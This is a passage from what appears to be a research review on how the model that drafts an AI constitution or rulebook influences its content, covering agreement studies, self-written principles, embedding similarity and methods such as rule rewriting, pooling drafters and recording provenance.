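| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-nano | 65.4% |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 72.2% |
| Same model, repeated | 80.5% |

The larger models from three different companies agreed with one another almost as often as a model agrees with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, had the lowest agreement with every other model. It may read the principles unusually, or it may vote erratically. If it votes erratically, it would also disagree with itself more than the others do, but the repeated runs are reported only as a single average, which does not show whether it does. Each pair's figure comes from only three datasets, with a margin of 6 to 17 points either way, so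 the order of the pairs is uncertain.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing models from different companies, on the grounds that models from one family share biases and their agreement therefore does not show that a constitution is clear. The advice is sensible, but company does not seem to be the main factor in the table, where GPT-4o agreed more often with DeepSeek than with the smaller model from its own family.

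Changing the executor had about as large an effect as changing the annotator. With the same principles, a language model and a majority vote made the same choice 73.4% of the time, and 78.4% with the refined principles. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with whatever applies it. The same executor therefore has to apply all the rulebooks in a comparison. If model A's judge applied A's rulebook and model B's judge applied B's, the decisions could differ even if the rulebooks were identical.

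### Constitutions that three models wrote for themselves

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, had three small models write constitutions from one collection of requests. The models were Granite 3.1 8B from IBM, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and Qwen2.5 7B from Alibaba. The method, called STaPLe (Self-Taught Principle Learning), works in rounds:

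1. The model answers a request.
2. It sees a good reference answer and proposes a principle that would bring its own answer closer to it.
3. It revises its answer using the principle, without the reference answer in view.
4. A program keeps the attempt only if the revision shares more wording with the reference answer than the first try did.
5. The researchers train the model on the successful attempts and begin a new round.

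This yielded thousands of principles. A program grouped those with similar meanings and kept one from each group, leaving 35 principles for Granite, 29 for Llama and 49 for Qwen.

All three constitutions call for clarity and empathy. Principles about clarity, conciseness and empathy account for most of the training examples in both Granite's and Llama's. Ramji and colleagues attribute this in Granite's case to the examples collected, a quarter of which came from a summarising task and another quarter from a dataset about harmlessness. The principles also repeat the same words. Nine of Granite's 35 begin with "Emphasize", and 22 of Qwen's 49 contain "clarity" or "clarify". Qwen's constitution has the most principles, but many are near duplicates, so a count would overstate its variety.

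Other differences could affect what an assistant does. Suppose a user asks whether an unfamiliar herbal remedy is safe with a common painkiller, and the assistant is not sure:

| Constitution | Relevant principle | What an assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Give "a plausible yet incomplete answer or an educated guess" if direct information is unavailable | Say that the combination is probably safe, and explain why |
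| Qwen | "Verify Information Accurately Before Providing" | Hold back an answer until it has checked |
| Granite | "Emphasize the Importance of Professional Medical Advice" | Tell the user to ask a pharmacist |

The last column is a guess about how an assistant would apply each principle, because Ramji and colleagues did not have the models apply one another's constitutions. Other entries in each constitution might also change the result. For example, a cautious assistant could put Llama's entry on avoiding harm ahead of the one on guessing.

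It is also unclear how far the constitutions reflect what the models value. A principle survived only if it improved the model's own answer, so each constitution is partly a list of the model's weaknesses. Llama may have written "Be more assertive in responses to known information" because it tended to hedge more than the reference answers did. A model that was already assertive would not write that principle, even if it valued assertiveness more. On this reading, two models with the same ideal could write different constitutions because they fell short of it in different ways. Ordinary drafting does not have this problem, because the drafter is not correcting its own answers.

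All three models improved by similar amounts when trained on the grouped principles. Win rates on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers, rose by 8.0 points for Llama, 8.6 for Granite and 9.5 for Qwen. As with the two lists from PRISM, different principles worked about equally well. The paper prints only one constitution per model, so it does not show whether Llama would write a principle about educated guesses again on a second run.

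### Ten models proposing laws

In Hota and Jokinen's *NomicLaw* (2025), models draft actual rules, whose content could be compared directly. Ten openly available models responded to four legal dilemmas about AI, including a collision involving a self-driving car and a symphony composed by an AI. In each of five rounds, every model proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one of the proposals. A winning proposal earned ten points. The researchers ran mixed groups with one copy of each model and uniform groups with five copies of a single model.

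The models clearly negotiated differently. In 120 rounds with mixed groups, DeepSeek-R1's proposals won 21 times, Llama 2's won 16 times, and Llama 3's and Gemma 3's won once each. Llama 3 voted for its own proposal in 44% of rounds, while Gemma 3 did so in 3%. These results do not show whether the models wrote different rules, because a proposal may win because it is a better rule, because the model that wrote it argues well, or because other models are reciprocating earlier support.

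Hota and Jokinen had two language models label each rule and argument with one of ten legal themes, such as justice, harm or consent. Justice was the most common theme. In the uniform groups it often made up more than 70% of proposals, and in the mixed groups it made up roughly 40% to 60% of proposals and arguments. Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models produces a wider range of themes.

The results for the uniform groups suggest that most of the models share a default theme, justice. All ten models took part in those groups, each with copies of itself, and the theme figures pool them. The pooled figures are more concentrated than those for the mixed groups, whereas they would be as varied if each model had its own favourite theme. These models probably moved away from justice only when they saw other models' proposals. However, the labelling models may also have used "justice" as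 a convenient label for anything vague.

A theme is also too broad to show what a rule permits. Two rules about the symphony could both appeal to fairness and receive the same label, even if one gave the copyright to the person who wrote the prompt and the other gave it to nobody. Hota and Jokinen acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether the models made distinct proposals or rephrased similar ones, so *NomicLaw* shows that models bargain differently but not whether they write different rules. Even a full comparison of the proposals would need care, because each model could read the others' rules before writing its next one.

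### Evidence that models write alike

Other research suggests that the choice of model matters little. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to 100 open-ended requests using *embeddings*. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

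similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers from a single model to the same request averaged more than 0.8 in 79% of cases. Switching to another model therefore added only slightly more variety than asking the same model again. Some answers shared phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

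If rulebooks behave like these answers, most of what a drafting model adds will be skew that other models share, and a developer will gain little by switching models. But a similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* reports a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Its current version adds that this range is only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline for answers to the same request.

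Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter comparison from answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as comparing time to a river or to a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having a language model label the texts.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
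| Same request, different ideas (model labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped embeddings) | 0.72 | 32% |

Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, in the same language and at a similar length, but some remains unexplained. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that 61.2% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Since both answers in each pair came from the same model, the excess is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble one another.

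*Artificial Hivemind* also measured the models' resemblance more directly. It pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and counted how many models had contributed to the 50 most similar answers. The average was about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the answers showed no sign of which model wrote them, and it would be 1 if each model's answers were completely distinct from the others'. Eight is between the two but closer to 1, so the models seem to overlap a good deal without being interchangeable. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that nobody knows what the count would be for 25 truly diverse writers.

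The human answers that could settle the dispute are hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but left it out of their paper because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. Researchers who recruit drafters online to get a human reference for rulebooks may have the same problem.

### Similar wording and different permissions

Even a perfect measure of similarity in wording or subject would not show whether different models write different rulebooks. Two sub-rules can share nearly all their words but permit opposite things, or look unrelated but lead to the same decisions. The following pairs are hand-written examples.

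| One sub-rule | Another sub-rule | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| If an adult asks about a legal but dangerous sport, explain the main risk and then help. | If an adult asks about a legal but dangerous sport, explain the main risk and then decline. | Opposite on every request |
| Help with a resignation letter unless the user seems upset. | Help with a resignation letter even if the user seems upset. | Different only for upset users |
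| Do not help a child with a major decision without a parent. | Anyone under 18 needs a guardian's approval before the assistant assists with a serious and lasting choice. | The same on nearly every request |

An embedding mostly captures what a text is about. The two sub-rules on dangerous sports cover the same topic, so they would probably score as highly similar, even though one assistant would help a climber and the other would not. The two on children share less wording and might well score lower. A developer who used embeddings to look for differences between rulebooks could therefore overlook the sports rule and spend time on the one about children.

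Schaeffer and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind between embeddings and ideas when they reworded their requests for metaphors, telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. A measure of how many directions the embeddings spread over rose from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be chance. The true number of ideas is uncertain because the labelling model failed to classify many more of the poetic answers than of the others. Similarly, two models could write rulebooks in very different styles that would treat any given user the same way.

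The scenario writers in the stress-testing study covered different topics, and GenRubric's rubrics differed in length, but neither difference shows how an assistant would treat a particular request.

### When two rulebooks are materially different

A difference between rulebooks matters to the people an assistant serves only if it changes how the assistant treats them. Two drafting models write *materially different* rulebooks if their rulebooks lead to different decisions on the same cases more often than two rulebooks from the same model do.

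For a simple decision, such as whether to help at once, the comparison takes a convenient form. Suppose models A and B each draft many rulebooks, and one fixed executor applies all of them to a case. Let p be the share of A's rulebooks under which the assistant helps at once, and q the same share for B. A random rulebook from A and a random one from B lead to different decisions with probability

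between = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two rulebooks from A differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two from B with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is

within = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

Subtracting one from the other gives

between − within = (p − q)²

The result is zero only if both models' rulebooks lead the assistant to help equally often in that case. Its average over all the cases measures how much the models differ beyond the variation between runs. The table shows three cases with invented numbers.

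| Case | A helps at once | B helps at once | Between | Within | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The widow's advertisement for her house | 90% | 30% | 66% | 30% | 36 points |
| The student's letter withdrawing to play poker | 60% | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| A twelve-year-old who wants to leave home | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Average | | | 38% | 26% | 12 points |

A developer who compares one rulebook from each model can expect them to lead to different decisions in 38% of cases, but the choice of model accounts for only 12 of those 38 percentage points. The poker letter adds to the 38 points but not to the 12, because A's rulebooks contradict one another on it as often as they contradict B's.

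The measure is a square, so a small value can correspond to a much larger gap between models. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, different annotators disagreed 8.3 percentage points more often than repeated runs of the same one. If the repeated votes behave like independent draws, two models' chances of voting for a given answer typically differ by about 29 points, since 0.29² ≈ 0.083. A developer should therefore also look at p − q for individual cases, because its sign shows which model's rulebooks are more willing to help.

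A researcher also needs to check that the executor follows the rulebook it is given. The small Qwen model that barely reacted when researchers reversed the meaning of its criteria would make almost any two rulebooks look the same. A stronger model might override bad sub-rules with its own judgment, as probably happened with GPT-4o-mini's principles. The researcher could test for both problems by including a rulebook with a few sub-rules deliberately reversed. If the executor's decisions on the affected cases do not change, a finding of no difference is not evidence that the rulebooks are alike. Repeating the test with an executor from another company would show whether the result depends on the choice of executor.

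The choice of cases matters at least as much. The rulebooks would seem to agree on nearly everything in a sample of everyday requests, most of them about recipes and spreadsheets, but might seem to disagree constantly in a sample of hard dilemmas. Both results would be correct, so a study should report them separately. The cases should also come from people or several models, so that they include users a single drafter never considered.

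No formula can set how large a difference between rulebooks has to be before it matters, because that depends on which requests they handle differently. Rulebooks that differ on one request in a hundred may be interchangeable if that request is about whether to add a caveat to a budget, but they are not if it comes from someone who is thinking about suicide.

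## Ways to reduce the drafting model's influence

A developer who doesn't want a rulebook to depend on the drafting model can tighten the wording, supply human material or use several drafters. These remedies act on different parts of R = H + b + d + e, where b is the skew shared by all the compared models, d is one model's own skew and e is the variation between runs. Most of the tests below measured agreement or accuracy rather than these terms, so we can only approximately match each remedy to a term.

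### Rewriting a rule until its readings agree

He and colleagues took the five rules with the most disagreement between readings and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite them. Their "panel" was a single judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, which applied each rule under the 12 interpretive strategies. The simpler of their two methods works like this:

1. Find conversations on which at least four of the 12 readings disagree with the rest.
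2. Show the small model the rule and three of these conversations, and ask for ten revisions.
3. Have the judge apply each revision under all 12 strategies, and keep the revision with the lowest average entropy.
4. Repeat until a round lowers the entropy by less than 0.01, for at most ten rounds.

The second method trains the small model by trial and error, with a reward for consistency and for staying close to the original text:

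reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original wording

The table shows the best revisions, tested on 5,000 conversations that the researchers had kept aside.

| Original rule (shortened) | Revision (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
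| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. A pancake recipe neither opposes nor promotes slavery, so it can comply with the revised rule under all 12 readings. This probably explains much of the fall in entropy, but it also changes what the rule requires. If a student asks for a neutral summary of slaveholders' arguments, the summary arguably breaks the original rule but satisfies the revision.

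Seven people checked whether the revisions had substantially changed the meaning. For the rule on slavery, a majority said no, but their average score of 0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1, means at least one disagreed. The simpler method did much worse on this check, although its prompt included an instruction to keep the rule's core intent. It turned the rule on long-term risks into a requirement that a response "include at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", apparently because the model had tailored the rule to one of its example conversations.

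The test used only one judge, so it does not show whether different models would agree more about the revised rules. Clearer wording probably leaves any model less to decide, which would reduce d and e. He et al. list a version with several judges as future work.

Even with several judges, the method would not reach b. Entropy measures only how much the judges' verdicts differ from one another, so it is zero whenever they agree, whatever the people who endorsed the principle meant. Suppose five cautious models judge two rewrites of "respect people's choices". They split three to two on how to apply "Help with any lawful choice", because some of them treat a dangerous choice as an exception. They all apply "Help once the user has confirmed that they know the risks" the same way. The algorithm selects the second rewrite, even if nine in ten of the people who endorsed the principle meant the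 first. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee agreement with the rulemaker's intent.

### Prescribing how to read a rule

A developer can also leave the rule unchanged and tell every model how to interpret it. He et al. tested this on a panel of five different models, using the five rules on which the panel disagreed most. Because the models were different, the results are relevant to d, at least for judges.

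| Rule (shortened) | Entropy with no instruction | Lowest entropy with a strategy | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | Treat whatever the rule leaves out as excluded |
| Desire solely humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Give every word its own meaning |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | Treat whatever the rule leaves out as excluded |
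| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Follow the rule's purpose |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | Read the parts as compatible |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because each is the best of 12 results on the same conversations. A strategy that works for one rule can fail for another. Treating omissions as exclusions did not help with the rule on caution, and refusing to stretch a rule to cases it doesn't cover slightly increased disagreement about human control. A developer would therefore have to choose a strategy for each rule and test it.

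Even then, an average entropy of 0.55 among five judges means that at least one still dissented in more than half of the conversations about the equality rule. One advantage of a prescribed reading is that people can see it and object to it. It could also reduce b if the people who endorsed the principle chose the reading, but an instruction chosen because it makes models agree has the same weakness as the rewritten rules.

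### Correcting principles with counterexamples

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* also describes ICAI+, a method for refining the principles that models derive from people's choices between answers. The model tests each principle on up to 100 pairs of answers. It discards a principle that applies to very few pairs, or that picks the answer people preferred less than 55% of the time. If a principle is right between 55% and about 65% of the time, the model sees examples of where the principle was right and wrong, then rewrites it.

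The rewritten principles tend to include exceptions. One favours the response with the most correct and complete information, "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Such exceptions leave less for the executor to settle. This fits the rise in agreement between a model judge and a plain majority vote, from 73.4% to 78.4%, though each figure has a margin of about four points.

Agreement between different models did not clearly rise after refinement. They voted the same way only 0.8 points more often, and their agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. The researchers attribute most of the fall to GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, which may have struggled with the more complex wording. ICAI+ therefore seems to make the way the principles are combined matter less, but there is little sign that it reduces d.

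The human choices also let ICAI+ affect b, since it drops any principle that predicts those choices badly, even one that all the models like. Accuracy on unseen comparisons rose modestly. The majority vote matched the human choice 64.6% of the time, up from 60.7%, and the model judge matched it 65.5% of the time, up from 64.5%. A choice between two answers doesn't record the reason for it, so the model has to guess what each exception should be.

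### Giving the drafter human material

People can give the reasons for their choices themselves, so that the drafting model doesn't have to guess them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two answers politely asked what this meant, and an annotator preferred the longer one. A model that saw only this choice might conclude that people want more detail. But the annotator had written that the shorter answer seemed "a little snarky" and that its request to rephrase the message in English was dismissive. Several models could easily make the same wrong guess, and comparing them would miss the shared error, but written reasons can correct it.

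Bell and colleagues collected such reasons, along with people's general statements about how AI should behave. GPT-4.1 models rephrased them as principles, a program grouped similar ones, and a model summarised the most central principles in each group. In a survey, participants preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone, for themselves and for widespread use. This suggests that people like the result, but it doesn't show how much of the drafting model's influence remains.

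The drafting model can also change what participants meant when it rephrases their requests. One participant asked for an AI that is friendly, remembers past conversations and is always respectful, and added, "Do not show me any vile or unethical responses." The model turned this into three principles. As printed, none of them mentions respect, and the last request has become "AI should not provide vile or unethical responses", which turns one person's wish about what to see into a rule for everyone. Participants could catch such changes if the developer showed them the principles written from their words.

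Another way to add human material is to show the drafting model rubrics written by experts. For each health question, Dhole and Agichtein's RubricRAG finds the 20 most similar questions in a collection and gives the model the physicians' rubrics for them. With these examples, Qwen3-14B missed 41% of physicians' criteria, down from 56%, and 42% of its own criteria matched none of theirs, also down from 56%.

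| What the drafting model received | Rank correlation with physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.43 |
| 20 random examples | 0.47 |
| 20 similar examples | 0.50 |
| 20 similar examples, without written-out reasoning | 0.55 |

Retrieving similar examples accounted for only part of the improvement. Random examples had already helped, and turning off the model's written-out reasoning helped at least as much as retrieval did. The retrieved examples also made the rubrics more repetitive. In the rubric for the woman in labour at a rural health post, one criterion awards ten points for advising a transfer and another deducts ten for failing to stress it, so an answer that doesn't mention a transfer can score 20 points lower than one that stresses it.

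Physicians' rubrics bring the drafter closer to H, which can reduce both b and d. Because the study used only one drafting model, it can't show how much of the improvement comes from reducing each. The examples don't settle questions the physicians never addressed, such as what to do if the woman in labour would rather stay.

It takes less work for people to write only general criteria and have a model fill in the details. CheckEval starts from general criteria written by people, and it recovered 53.8% of the human criteria in RubricBench, more than any other method. Zhang and colleagues think this starting point is the likely reason, though the methods also differ in other ways.

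Better coverage did not lead to better verdicts. With DeepSeek-V3.2, CheckEval's rubrics led to the answer people preferred 53.8% of the time (the same figure by coincidence), compared with 57.8% for those of a method called OpenRubric. About 69% of CheckEval's criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics, and some of these may have outweighed the useful ones. A developer who asks the public for general headings should therefore expect the drafting model to still have a lot of influence over what goes under them.

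### Pooling and comparing several drafters

Pooling can mean taking an equal share of sub-rules from each of several drafting models. Over many runs, this averages out d and e but leaves b.

Developers may prefer to have the models vote on what to keep, but voting can make the models' shared skew worse. In an invented example, human drafters add a delay to 40% of sub-rules about risky choices and include a useful exemption in 90%. Models A, B and C add the delay to 60%, 70% and 80% of theirs and include the exemption in 40%, 50% and 60%. The table assumes that the models make these decisions independently.

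| Way of pooling | Sub-rules with the delay | Sub-rules with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Human drafters, for comparison | 40% | 90% |
| Take a third of the sub-rules from each model | 70% | 50% |
| Keep what at least two models wrote | 79% | 50% |
| Keep what any model wrote | 98% | 88% |
| Keep only what all three wrote | 34% | 12% |

Taking a third from each model cancels the differences between them but leaves the skew they share, which is 30 points too many delays and 40 points too few exemptions. A majority vote raises delays to 79%, because it favours whatever most models tend to write. The developer could come close to the human figures by keeping a delay only if all three models wrote it and an exemption if any of them did. But the developer would need the human figures first, because nothing in the three drafts would suggest treating delays and exemptions differently.

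Sampling one model repeatedly reduces only e, so pooling different models should help more. But the GenRubric comparison suggests a limit to what pooling can do, because the rubrics from all seven drafting models ranked answers quite differently from the experts' own rubrics. Five of those models come from Chinese companies and two from American ones, so including drafters from both countries would not by itself have removed the gap. Those rubrics mostly concerned answer quality, though, and drafters from different countries might differ more on family duties or religion.

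Comparing drafts from different models may be more useful than averaging them. Where the drafts differ, at least one model has made a choice that the principle did not settle, and people can make that choice themselves. The three generators in the stress-testing study left different gaps, which suggests that one model may write a scenario that another refuses to write. Reviewers also need to read some of the sub-rules that all the drafts share, such as the exception for children.

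### What a published rulebook should record

Publishing how a rulebook was made does not change any of the terms, but it allows other people to measure them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* recommends reporting which model proposed the principles, which applied each one and which made the final decision. A rulebook would need a fuller record:

| What to record | Why another team needs it |
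|---|---|
| The drafting model's exact version and settings | A later version, or the same one with reasoning turned off, may draft differently. |
| The principles as supplied, the full prompt and any examples | Another model can then receive the same instructions. |
| The number of runs and how the developer chose among them | One draft picked from 50 may be unusual for that model. |
| Every discarded draft and refusal, with the reason | The gaps may cluster around particular topics or groups. |
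| Every change people made, and who made it | Otherwise readers may attribute an editor's choice to the model. |
| The judge model and its prompt | The same rulebook can lead to different decisions under another judge. |

Rejected drafts can be informative. He and colleagues published the revisions from all their methods, so readers can learn about the compulsory song. The drafts should also stay available after the model is gone, since nobody can now rerun the GPT-3 summaries.

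Recording by hand which model wrote each draft can lead to mistakes. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* attributes one pair of example constitutions to Gemini 2.5 Flash in the text and to DeepSeek v3.1 in the caption. A program that saves the model's name with each draft would prevent this.

Redrafting need not be expensive. The researchers estimate that the results in that paper took about 350,000 model calls and cost $250. With the full record, another team could estimate d and e by running a second model on the same instructions. To estimate b, they would also have to give those instructions to human drafters, so the prompt should make sense to both people and models.
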